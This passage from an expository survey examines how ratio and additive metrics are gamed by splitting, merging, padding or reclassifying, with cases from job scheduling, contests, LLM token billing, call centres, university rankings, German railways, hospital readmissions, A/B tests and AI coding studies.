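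| Expected finishing time (hours) | User with 4 hours of work | User with 3 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first, no split | 7 | 3 |
| Shortest first, after the split | 4 | 7 |
| Proportional rule, no split | 5.71 | 4.71 |
| Proportional rule, after the split | 5.71 | 5.40 |

The second user waits longer after the split because each 2-hour piece is more likely than a 4-hour job to run before the 3-hour job. A split-proof rule removes the motive for splitting, but a user who splits jobs out of habit, or to annoy a rival, can still make others wait longer.

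The lottery is less efficient than running the shortest jobs first. For any two jobs of sizes $x$ and $y$, shortest-first service makes the longer job wait for the shorter. Under the lottery, the expected delay the two jobs cause each other is $2xy/(x+y)$, which is less than twice the size of the shorter job. Total expected delay is therefore never more than twice the minimum, and it can be much closer to the minimum. In the example it rises from 10 hours to about 10.4. Moulin proves that among split-proof rules that build the order by repeated draws of this kind, only the Proportional rule keeps total expected delay within twice the minimum. The guarantee against splitting and merging assumes that users care only about their expected wait, which may not be true of someone with a fixed deadline.

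*On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* (Moulin, 2007) examines whether a machine could keep the efficient order, shortest jobs first, and charge users for any advantage they gain by merging or splitting jobs. If the operator can see how long each job is but not whose it is, a system of cash transfers can prevent either merging or splitting, but not both. Preventing splitting is more demanding because it conflicts with several simple tests of fairness that are compatible with preventing merging.

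### Paying for progress in a contest

The size of an improvement isn't always the right basis for credit. Cutting a program's running time from 10 seconds to 9 may be easy, while cutting it from 2 seconds to 1 may take months. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) addresses this problem in open contests where anyone, human or AI agent, can submit an improvement to a shared solution. Each accepted improvement becomes the public starting point for the next.

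A step in such a contest has a starting score $a$ and a finishing score $b$. For splitting and merging to have no effect, the reward $r$ must satisfy

$$r(a,c)=r(a,b)+r(b,c)$$

for every intermediate score $b$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the reward for going all the way from the contest's initial score to $x$. Then $r(a,b)=\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)$. The organiser can choose a curve $\Phi$ that pays more for late progress than for early progress, but must fix it in advance.

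Other formulas reward either merging or splitting. A reward equal to the square of the gain pays 100 for one step of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so contestants gain by merging steps. A reward of $100 per unit plus a bonus of $50 per step pays an extra $50 each time a contestant splits a step. Contestants can sometimes split their gains this way. In one contest to prove mathematical bounds, a solver made five consecutive improvements of 0.01 bits each, though nothing suggests that this was a manipulation.

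An organiser can prevent splitting and still have a lot of freedom over who gets the money. Zanolini and Le applied two price curves, neither of which rewards splitting, to the 91 recorded steps of a contest to train a language model as fast as possible. A fixed price per second saved would have paid 85% of the budget to the first ten steps, compared with 43% under a price based on the logarithm of training time.

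The result also depends on exact measurement. AI training runs vary by chance, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. Zanolini and Le tested a change that only renamed a variable, comparing one run of the new version with one of the old. The change passed 8 times out of 20, and at $100 for each thousandth of a point of measured gain, those passes would have earned $8,480. Contestants collect money when chance raises the measured gain but pay nothing back when chance lowers it, so payment is the larger of zero and the measured gain, which isn't additive. If two pieces have measured gains of 5 and −3, the contestant earns 5 by submitting them separately and 2 by submitting them together.

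One proposed remedy is to remeasure accepted changes on fresh runs and charge a fee for every submission. In a simulation, a fee of $61.78 removed the expected profit from submitting useless changes, but the guarantee against splitting requires a fee about twice as large. Honest contestants pay the fee too. The calculation also assumes a limit on how much each program's results vary, which contestants can exceed because they write the programs. Useless changes with twice the assumed variation still made a profit of $10,036 after fees.

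### Paying for text by the token

Companies that sell access to language models generally charge a fixed price per token, but the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way and has no record of how the model produced it.

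The cost of generating the answer doesn't depend on how many tokens the provider reports, so the revenue from each extra reported token is profit. Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport, because a dishonest company could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens, and earn the same amount per answer while attracting customers who compare advertised prices.

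One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose the probability the model gave to each token. Many systems choose each token only from the most likely candidates, which together account for a proportion $p$ of the probability. A customer could then challenge a bill that included tokens the model could never have chosen. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest tokenization of an output that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

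A dishonest provider can overstate the number of tokens without finding the longest possible tokenization. A simple program can repeatedly split the output token with the highest number in the model's vocabulary, usually a long one, into two. After a set number of splits, it checks whether the model could have produced the result. If so, it reports the longer version, and otherwise it reports the original tokenization.

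Artola Velasco and colleagues tried this on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, with the models set to choose words more randomly than usual. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, the program could overcharge customers by up to 11.2% when $p$ was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. Checking the altered version uses computing time, but profits still rose by more than 10.5% when $p$ was 0.99. The study shows that a provider could do this but offers no evidence that any does. The researchers also address the objection that contracts and reputation would deter such fraud. They reply that firms in other industries have cheated when customers couldn't check what they were getting, as carmakers did with emissions data.

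Their preferred solution is to change the pricing rule so that the provider has no reason to misreport tokens. They consider rules that add up a price for each token. If two ways of dividing the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. In most systems, single characters are also tokens, so a provider could report any text one character at a time. The price of a text must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters, which is a fixed price per character if all characters cost the same.

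The main objection to charging per character is that a provider's costs depend on tokens. Suppose a company charges 1 cent per token, spends 0.6 cents generating each one, and averages four characters per token. It could switch to the equivalent price of 0.25 cents per character. An answer of 100 tokens and 400 characters would still bring in $1.00 and cost 60 cents to generate. But an answer of 100 tokens and 200 characters would bring in only 50 cents, so the company would lose 10 cents.

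Artola Velasco and colleagues accept that profit margins would vary. They propose using the average ratio of tokens to characters in past answers to set the price per character, which keeps the average margin unchanged. When they tested this on the same Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the original margin. They add that varying margins would reward companies for developing models that fit more text into each token.

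The losses would be uneven, though, because they came from answers with few characters per token, such as those to prompts in languages other than English. A company paid by the character would have a reason to neglect customers who write in those languages. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a company could charge more for some scripts, but that would not distinguish between two languages that use the same alphabet.

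Bills can also vary when everyone is honest. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found that models often produce the same text with different tokens, even in response to the same prompt and particularly in languages other than English, so two customers can pay different prices for identical answers. They propose keeping the price per token but restricting the model to one standard way of dividing each text, the one used in training, and report little difference in the models' performance or speed. A customer with a copy of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could then recount the bill. This works only if the provider publishes the tokenizer it really uses, and Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that it might publish a different one.

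Another option is to audit the provider. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a trusted third-party auditor access to information about how the model generated its answers. The auditor would examine the answers one by one, using a statistical test, and stop once the evidence of misreporting was strong enough.

### Padding and avoiding hard work

A provider paid by the character can still earn more by making its model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways a provider could secretly lengthen a model's answers, and finds that all five substantially increase the bill while largely preserving the answers' usefulness. Counting characters correctly does not prevent this, because the customer does receive the extra text.

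The study proposes a test that customers can run themselves, based on the observation that attempts to lengthen an answer have diminishing returns. The customer adds an instruction like one a dishonest provider might use. If the answers grow much less than expected, the provider may already have been lengthening them.

The translator scored by errors per 1,000 words can also improve the score by choosing which words to translate. The score starts at 3, from 30 errors in 10,000 words. Taking on another 10,000 words of simple, repetitive text with only 10 errors lowers it to 2. Turning down a difficult 2,000-word contract that accounts for 14 of the original errors also lowers it to 2, since that leaves 16 errors in 8,000 words. Dividing documents doesn't change the score, because the errors and words in the parts add up to the same totals.

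A total that adds up correctly can still discourage difficult work if much of the work's value appears in other people's results. Zanolini and Le describe a change that improves a score by 1 on its own and raises the value of three later changes by other people from 1 to 4 each. At $100 per unit, the first contributor earns $100, although 9 of the 12 units that follow depend on that contribution. A contestant with a choice would do better to wait for someone else to do the groundwork.

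Paying people whenever later contestants credit their work would bring back the problem of false names, since a contestant could credit a second account of their own. Zanolini and Le prove that if honest and false credit look the same, a rule that neither rewards false credit nor penalises honest credit can pay no more for a credit than the cost of lying. They suggest instead removing the earlier change and measuring how much of the later gain disappears. This works only if the later solution can run without the earlier one. They tried it on 24 pairs of mathematical proofs from one contest, deleting the earlier solver's work and trying to rebuild the later proof. The build failed in 22 cases and ran out of time in the other two.

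## Records from hospitals, call centres, universities and railways

Call centres commonly judge staff by average service time, the total time agents spend on calls divided by the number of calls they answer. An agent can lower this average by ending calls early, because a three-second call adds as much to the denominator as a ten-minute one. Records from workplaces like these can show how often people do this and how much it changes the score.

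### Hanging up on customers

In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) analysed a year of calls to an Israeli bank's small call centre. In 1999 about 450,000 callers asked to speak to an agent, and about 80% of them got through. From January to October, 7% of answered calls lasted less than 10 seconds. The manager discovered that on most of these calls the agent had hung up to get extra rest. The centre took steps to stop this in October, after many customers had complained, according to a longer version of the study. In November and December only 2% of answered calls were that short, and average service time was 200 seconds, up from 185.

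Hanging up on a customer is a form of padding, since it adds a call of almost zero seconds to the average. If the customer rings back, it is also splitting, because one request has become two calls. The centre records the first call as answered, so hanging up also improves the recorded share of callers who reach an agent.

The call records suggest that the end of the hang-ups explains only part of the 15-second rise. If the very short calls averaged 5 seconds, the other calls must have averaged about 199 seconds in the first ten months, and cutting the share of short calls from 7% to 2% would have raised the overall average by just under 10 seconds. Calls about the bank's website, which took about 400 seconds each, also grew from 3% of answered calls in the first ten months to 8% in the last two, which would have added roughly another 10 seconds. Together the two effects exceed the actual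 rise, so other calls must have become shorter. For ordinary banking calls, by far the largest category, the average fell from 181 seconds to 177 even though the hang-ups had almost stopped.

One agent, whose figures are clearer, made almost a quarter of the centre's very short calls between January and October. The last row of the table is again based on an assumed average of 5 seconds for those calls.

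| July 1999 | One agent | Whole centre |
|---|---|---|
| Calls under 10 seconds | 36% | 8% |
| Average service time, all calls | 140 seconds | 182 seconds |
| Average without the very short calls | about 215 seconds | about 198 seconds |

The agent was 23% faster than the centre on the reported average, but probably a little slower on calls where a conversation took place. Some of that second difference may come from the kinds of call the agent took. The agent's very short calls fell from 455 in October to 4 in November. A drop that abrupt, just after management stepped in, is hard to explain by a change in what customers wanted.

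The practice lasted for at least ten months, partly because of how call centres store their data. Brown and colleagues note that most centres keep only simple averages for all the calls in a fixed interval, often half an hour. A few 3-second calls among dozens of normal ones barely move such an average, but they form an obvious spike at the left-hand end of a chart of individual call lengths.

The bank's agents hung up on customers to rest, and the study doesn't report that they had a target for average service time. Brown and colleagues say that agents elsewhere often hang up because their employers overemphasize short calls or the number of calls handled. The Israeli data are therefore good evidence of how padding changes an average, but much weaker evidence that a target causes the padding.

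### Classes of 19

The US News & World Report ranking of American universities gives 8% of its weight to class size. The Columbia mathematician Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, explains that the publisher sorts each university's undergraduate classes into five bands and takes a weighted average:

$$S=w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3+w_4p_4+w_5p_5.$$

Here $p_1$ is the percentage of classes with fewer than 20 students, $p_2$ to $p_4$ are the percentages with 20–29, 30–39 and 40–49, and $p_5$ is the percentage with 50 or more. The publisher keeps the weights secret, but smaller classes get more credit. The unit is a class, and the university decides how many classes to run and how many students to allow in each.

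A university can raise this score without hiring more teachers. Suppose it has four classes of 23 students and one of 60. If it moves four students from each small class into the large one, it will have four classes of 19 and one of 76.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four smaller classes | 23 students each | 19 students each |
| One large class | 60 students | 76 students |
| Classes under 20 | 0% | 80% |
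| Classes of 50 or more | 20% | 20% |
| Average class size | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Class size for the average student | 37.6 | 47.5 |

The extra 16 students in the large class did not hurt the university in the ranking because that class was already in the bottom band. The average class size also stays the same, since the numbers of students and classes don't change. But half of the students are now in a class of 76, so the average in the last row, which is taken over students instead of classes, gets worse.

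Clemson University in South Carolina reportedly did something close to this. In a 2009 conference talk about the university's campaign to climb the rankings, its former director of institutional research, Catherine Watt, said that the easiest moves concerned class size, and that Clemson had significantly increased its share of classes with fewer than 20 students, according to Inside Higher Ed. Myers (2009), in *Rankings*, a blog post summarising a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report, describes Clemson reducing classes from 23 students to 19 while letting those above 50 grow unchecked. "Two or three students here and there, what a difference it can make," Watt said, as quoted in Mother Jones' *How to Game the College Rankings*. Clemson had risen from 38th to 22nd among public universities, but it had also made several other changes, such as admitting students more selectively.

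The Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools* reports that Clemson called the reported statements "outrageous" and denied that rankings drove all its decisions, and that Watt later appeared to back away from the statements. But years later, Clemson's student newspaper, The Tiger, supported the part about class size. It reported that the university had for years capped many classes at 19 students because US News tracks the percentage of classes with fewer than 20. In the 2021–22 academic year, a pandemic hiring freeze forced some departments to exceed the cap.

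Setting the cap at 19 is evidence that the under-20 threshold influenced the decision. A university might have good educational reasons to cap its classes, but they wouldn't favour 19 much over 20. Where managers have a threshold in mind, class sizes should bunch just below it, with many classes of 18 or 19 and few of 20 or 21. Bunching shows that the threshold influenced decisions, but not whether students lost by it, since a university can also reduce a class from 23 to 19 by paying for an extra class. Even with the caps, Clemson's share of classes under 20 was not unusually high. The Tiger puts it at 37.7% in the 2022 rankings, and Thaddeus gives a median of 47.9% for all the national universities.

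### Columbia's corrected figures

Columbia University told US News that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest figure of any university in the top 100. Thaddeus checked this against the university's public directory of classes, which lists each class's enrolment. The directory doesn't show which classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the percentage for the two extremes, in which either none or all of the 939 graduate-level classes in doubt had undergraduates in them. He concluded that the true figure was probably between 62.7% and 66.9%. Columbia had also reported that 8.9% of its undergraduate classes had 50 or more students, a share Thaddeus estimated at 10.6% to 12.4%.

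In September 2022, Columbia University conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". It had reported too many classes with fewer than 20 students and too few with 20 to 29. The corrected figures for autumn 2021 show that 57% of classes had fewer than 20 students, 74% had fewer than 25 and 77% had fewer than 30.

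Putting classes in the wrong band cannot explain the whole gap. Even if Columbia had counted every class under 30 as under 20, it would have reached only 77%, not 82.5%. The rest must come from a different list of classes or from a different year. The 2022 ranking used data from autumn 2019 and autumn 2020, and Thaddeus found that classes were growing steadily over the period.

The corrected figures also suggest that Columbia had not trimmed its classes to suit the ranking. About 17% of them had 20 to 24 students, just too many to meet the threshold, and only 3% had 25 to 29. A university that managed its enrolments as Clemson reportedly did would have reduced many of those classes of 20 to 24 to 19 students. Anyone could find Columbia's misreporting by comparing its report with its class lists, as Thaddeus did from public web pages. The same check would not reveal the rearranging that Clemson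 is said to have done, because a class reported as having 19 students would really have 19.

The share of small classes also depends on what counts as a class. The guidelines that US News follows exclude laboratory and discussion sections attached to a lecture, individual music lessons, and classes with only one student. If discussion sections counted, a university could add 11 weekly discussion groups of 18 or 19 students to a 200-student lecture and report 12 classes, 92% of them small.

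Thaddeus found a larger discrepancy in another ratio, the percentage of teaching staff who work full-time. This measure makes up 1% of the ranking and counts each part-time teacher as a third of a person, so a university with $F$ full-time and $P$ part-time staff scores $F/(F+P/3)$.

| Columbia's non-medical staff | Full-time | Part-time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported to US News | 1,601 | 173 | 96.5% |
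| As reported to the US government | 1,583 | 1,662 | 74.1% |

The numerators are almost the same, so nearly the whole difference comes from about 1,500 part-time teachers who appear in only one denominator. US News excludes a few groups, such as people who stand in for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus thinks these are too small to explain the gap, which he calls puzzling. He also notes that graduation rates and similar outcomes make up more than a third of the ranking, and that Columbia would do far worse on some of these measures if they included its many transfer students.

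### Trains that never arrive

Germany's state-owned railway, Deutsche Bahn, counts a train as on time if it arrives less than six minutes late, as DW explains. Its punctuality rate is the number of on-time trains divided by the number that ran. Cancelled trains are in neither count, so cancelling a train that is running 50 minutes late keeps it from lowering the rate. Deutsche Bahn runs the trains, decides which ones to cancel, and publishes the figures.

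Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* summarises an investigation by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, based on internal memoranda and staff group chats. The magazine reported that Deutsche Bahn had tried to improve its statistics by cancelling trains that could have run. One example was ICE 616, an express from Munich to Hamburg, which the company cancelled on 16 September, citing a sudden staff shortage. Deutsche Bahn broadly denies the allegation.

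Cancellations have increased. Logan (2025), in *4 percent of Deutsche Bahn trains cancelled in 2024*, cites transport ministry figures showing that the share of long-distance trains cancelled rose from 1% in 2019 to 4% in 2024, and the share of regional trains from 1% to 5%. *In Germany, Deutsche Bahn train cancellations rise to a two-year high* (2026) gives more recent ministry figures. In the first half of 2026, 8% of long-distance services were fully or partly cancelled, up from about 5% a year earlier, and 58.7% were on time.

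The two sets of ministry figures don't form a single series. The second puts cancellations at 12% in the first half of 2024, when train drivers were on strike. Even with no cancellations in the second half, the rate for the year would be about 6%, not 4%. This is probably because the higher figure includes trains that completed only part of their route. A railway can therefore have two accurate cancellation rates for the same year, depending on whether it counts those trains as cancelled.

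These numbers put a rough limit on how much cancellations can inflate the punctuality rate. If 8 of every 100 trains scheduled in the first half of 2026 did not run, and 58.7% of the other 92 were on time, then 54 trains were punctual. A passenger who picked a train from the timetable therefore had a 54% chance that it would run and be on time. The real chance was somewhat better, because some of the 8 covered part of their route.

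The possible effect of deliberate cancellations is smaller. If the company had cancelled only 5 trains in 100, as in the year before, and the other 3 had all run late, 54 of 95 trains would have been on time, or 56.8%. So even if the company made all 3 extra cancellations to protect its figures, it gained about 2 percentage points.

Cancellations were not enough to hide the decline in German railway punctuality. Punctuality on long-distance routes fell from 62.5% in 2024 to 60.1% in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026), and DW reports a record low of 55% in the autumn of 2025. Cancellations and delays rose together, as one would expect if worn-out track, broken trains and missing staff caused both. There can also be a good operational reason to cancel the last part of a late train's route, since turning round early can let it start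 the return journey on time for the passengers waiting for it.

The timetable records all of these cases as "cancelled". The allegation is therefore based on memoranda and chat messages, which can show what the staff had in mind, and not on the statistics. Punctuality rates also count trains, not people. A cancelled train might have carried 700 passengers or 70, and those passengers might have waited 20 minutes for another train or missed the last connection home.

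### Episodes and readmissions in hospitals

In the early 1990s England's National Health Service measured hospital activity by "finished consultant episodes". An episode is a period of care under one consultant, or senior specialist, so a patient who moves from one consultant to another during a single stay counts twice. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients who stay for six days each. If 40 of them change consultants once, the hospital reports 140 episodes averaging 4.3 days instead of 100 averaging 6, so it appears busier and quicker.

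Hospitals control both the handovers and how they record them. But episodes per stay can also rise because staff keep more careful records or because hospitals change how they work, for example by having one team assess all emergency patients before passing each to the right department. Counting stays as well as episodes shows how much of a rise in activity comes from extra handovers, but not why they happened.

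A dispute about American hospitals has produced much better evidence. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, tracks how many patients return soon after they leave:

$$\text{readmission rate}=\frac{\text{discharges followed by another admission within 30 days}}{\text{all discharges}}.$$

A law passed in 2010 created penalties for hospitals with more readmissions than expected, given how ill their patients were. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Instead of readmitting a patient who comes back, however, a hospital can keep them "under observation", possibly in the same kind of bed and with the same tests. Medicare treats observation as outpatient care, so the return doesn't count as a readmission.

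If 20 of 100 discharged patients return and the hospital places 4 of them under observation instead of readmitting them, its readmission rate falls from 20% to 16%. Observation can also raise the rate by reducing the number of discharges. If the hospital had instead used observation for the first visits of 10 mild cases, only one of whom would have returned, it would have 19 readmissions from 90 discharges, a rate of 21.1%. As in the Will Rogers phenomenon, the average changes because the patients who remain in the group are sicker.

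Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, examined whether hospitals had replaced readmissions with observation stays. They followed 3,387 hospitals from 2007 to 2015 and compared conditions that carried penalties with those that did not.

| Within 30 days of discharge | 2007 | 2015 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
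| Readmitted, penalised conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% | −3.7 |
| Readmitted, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% | −2.2 |
| Under observation, penalised conditions | 2.6% | 4.7% | +2.1 |
| Under observation, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% | +1.7 |

Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that reclassifying did not explain the fall in readmissions for the penalised conditions, even though observation rose by more than half as much as readmissions fell. They gave two reasons. Readmissions fell fastest soon after the law passed and then more slowly, while observation rose steadily throughout. Also, the hospitals where observation grew most were not the ones where readmissions fell most.

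The conditions without penalties support the same conclusion. Readmissions fell 1.5 points more for the penalised conditions than for the others, while the use of observation rose only 0.4 points more, so reclassifying could explain at most about a quarter of the extra fall. However, hospitals might have changed their habits for all patients at once, which would make the other conditions an unfair baseline. Hospitals also had a separate reason to use observation more, because Medicare's auditors were challenging short admissions that they considered unnecessary and demanding the money back.

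A later study by Wadhera and colleagues (2019), *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions targeted by the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the United States*, counted observation stays and emergency department visits as well as readmissions from January 2012 to October 2015. Readmissions for the penalised conditions kept falling, but observation stays and emergency visits that ended with the patient going home each rose about as fast, so total returns went up slightly.

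The two studies are compatible. The steepest fall in readmissions came between 2010 and 2012, mostly before the later study's data begin. The researchers also asked different questions. Zuckerman and colleagues looked for a swap between two categories within each hospital, while Wadhera and colleagues asked whether patients were coming back less often. Hospitals may not have used observation to avoid penalties, but the official rate after 2012 still understated how many patients needed to return. It is harder to say whether those patients were worse off, because a day under observation may be the right treatment for someone who would once have spent four days on a ward.

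## Randomised experiments on websites and programmers

Random assignment in an A/B test fixes how many users are in each group, but page loads, sessions and clicks happen after assignment, so the new version can change their number and type.

### Page loads and clicks at MSN

In the MSN experiment that opened links in new tabs, the home page's average loading time rose 8.32% and the number of loads fell 7.8%, so total loading time hardly changed (1.0832 × 0.922 = 0.999). If the remaining loads were no slower than before, the loads that no longer happened must have taken almost no time, which is plausible for a page the browser had already stored.

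Dmitriev and colleagues recommend breaking such a metric into parts until it is clear which part changed. Here, the analyst can separate the page loads that followed a press of the back button from the others. Only the number of back-button loads differs between the experimental groups, so the average time for the other loads gives a fair comparison.

They also suggest separating users who opened the home page once from those who opened it more often. That comparison is riskier because the new tabs affect which users are in each category. Someone who follows a link and comes back opens the home page twice under the old design but only once under the new one, so the users who opened it once are not the same kind of people in the two groups.

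When MSN moved a block of links up its home page, displays of the block rose 200% and clicks on it rose 74%, so clicks per display fell to 1.74/3.00, or 58% of the old rate. This 42% drop is close to the reported 40%, which needn't match exactly because it is an average of individual users' click rates. The click rate for the whole page stayed flat because clicks on the block replaced clicks on other links. Revenue rose because the block's links earned more than the ones that lost clicks. The change was therefore good for MSN, though there is no sign that readers found more to click on.

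### Sample ratio mismatch

Before trusting a result, experimenters check that the groups are the expected size. If a company divides 1,000,000 users evenly at random, each group should have about 500,000. The difference between groups of 501,500 and 498,500 is small, but a chi-square test, which compares the observed numbers with the expected ones, shows that chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3 times in 1,000.

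Experimenters call this a sample ratio mismatch. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that it usually means the groups contain different kinds of people, often different enough to invalidate the whole experiment. For example, a new page might crash on old phones before it can record the visit, leaving only people with newer phones in that group. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, which draws on tests of more than 25 products at four companies, compares a mismatch to a fever because it is easy to detect but has many possible causes.

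The same check works on the units of a particular metric, such as page loads. A mismatch there can come from faulty data. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to its iPhone app and saw changes in the share of attempted calls that connected, although the test had nothing to do with calls. Dmitriev and colleagues classify this as lost data, where the company receives records of only some events. But a mismatch in page loads can also be a real effect of the product, as it was with the new tabs. In both cases, the two averages cover different sets of events.

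A ratio can mislead even when the experiment passes the check. The click rate for MSN's block of links was an average over users, and the two groups had the expected numbers of users, so there was no mismatch to detect. The rate still fell by 40% because the number of displays used to calculate each user's rate had changed. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore advise companies to report the numerator and denominator alongside every ratio.

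### Averaging over users or over page views

For Microsoft's experimenters, averaging users' rates has advantages besides a fixed number of users. It stops a few very active people from dominating the result, tends to detect smaller effects, and makes the margin of error easier to calculate. As Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) explain, standard statistical tests assume independent observations. That assumption holds for different users but not for one person's page views, since someone who clicks on one page may be more likely to click on the next.

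The ratio of totals corresponds to what the company receives. If one user clicks 10 times in 100 page views and another clicks once in 2, the average of their click rates is 30%. That rate would suggest about 31 clicks from the 102 views, but there were 11. A website that earns money per click needs the ratio of totals to predict its income.

Another option is to divide a total by a number that the new version cannot change. *Ratio metrics* suggests dividing total clicks or listening time by the number of registered users in each group, including those who have stopped using the product. However, Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker note that most experiments identify users by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone with two browsers can count as two users.

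### Worse search results and more searches

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, ran an experiment with a bug that produced very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Both metrics had a sound denominator, the fixed number of users, but queries per user counted failed searches as well as successful ones.

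The bug exposed a conflict with one of Bing's main business goals, which was to raise its share of all queries on all search engines. To find a better measure for experiments, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

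A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment determines the number of users, so that number doesn't help in judging the result. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling and fall because they have given up, so a lower number is good only if people still find their answers. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues made a key part of Bing's measure of success because they reasoned that satisfied people come back more often.

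Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If poor results raise the number of queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user later loses patience and has only 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8, lower than at the start. An experiment that ended before then would record only the increase.

Sessions are also an imperfect unit. Kohavi and colleagues would rather count the tasks that users bring to the search engine, but Bing had no good way to identify those tasks. Someone who fails to find an answer and tries again an hour later has one task but two sessions, so bad results could in principle raise sessions per user as well.

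### Counting pull requests

Researchers who study AI coding tools face a similar choice of what to count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, although a single study typically uses five. A common one is the number of pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program's code. If an AI tool leads programmers to divide their work into smaller pull requests, the count rises even if they get no more done.

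*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three field experiments with GitHub Copilot, then a tool that autocompleted code as programmers typed. Microsoft randomly offered it to about half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, and the consulting firm Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in July 2023. An anonymous electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in the study, in random order over about six weeks.

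Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. This estimate applies to developers who tried the tool because they were offered it, and many who were offered it did not try it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by about 5%, which was not statistically significant.

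Cui and colleagues argue that a company's customs keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Commits, the smaller updates that programmers save as they work, provide a rough test of this. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, which implies about 7% fewer commits per pull request. That is consistent with slightly smaller pull requests, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that their size changed, and the size of a commit can change too. The researchers used the number of files each pull request modified to adjust one of their measures of quality, but they do not report whether the number of files per request changed.

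The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from roughly 60% to 66%. At Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often, but the proportion of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, possibly because they were accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after large layoffs. In that experiment, pull requests fell by 39% and commits rose by 43%, though neither change was statistically significant. Including it lowers the estimated overall increase in pull requests from 26% to 21%.

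The companies did not publish a plan fixing their measures before the experiments. A registry entry by Peng (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, dates from after the experiments ended and lists pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to compile the code) as primary outcomes. These increased by 26%, 14% and 38% respectively, so how useful Copilot appears depends considerably on the choice of unit.

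The gap between units is much larger for newer tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting agents that write and edit code under a programmer's supervision, developers produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases (versions published for others to use). These figures suggest about five times as many lines per pull request, so splitting requests cannot explain the pattern, although some of the extra lines may be unnecessary. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. The study was not randomised, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may account for some of the increases.

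Pull requests can also differ greatly between settings. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), developers on GitHub opened about 5 pull requests a day, whereas the Microsoft developers in Cui's study completed 0.86 a week before they got Copilot. Some of this difference is because Hua selected people who were already using AI tools on public projects. But in a sample of 2,019 of the GitHub requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so completing such a request does not show that a colleague found the work acceptable.

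This limits what Hua's main result can show. A US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, forcing its users to switch to weaker models. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had not used it. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. But the share was already about 93% before the model's release, so even a much better model had little room to raise it.

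### Timing tasks chosen in advance

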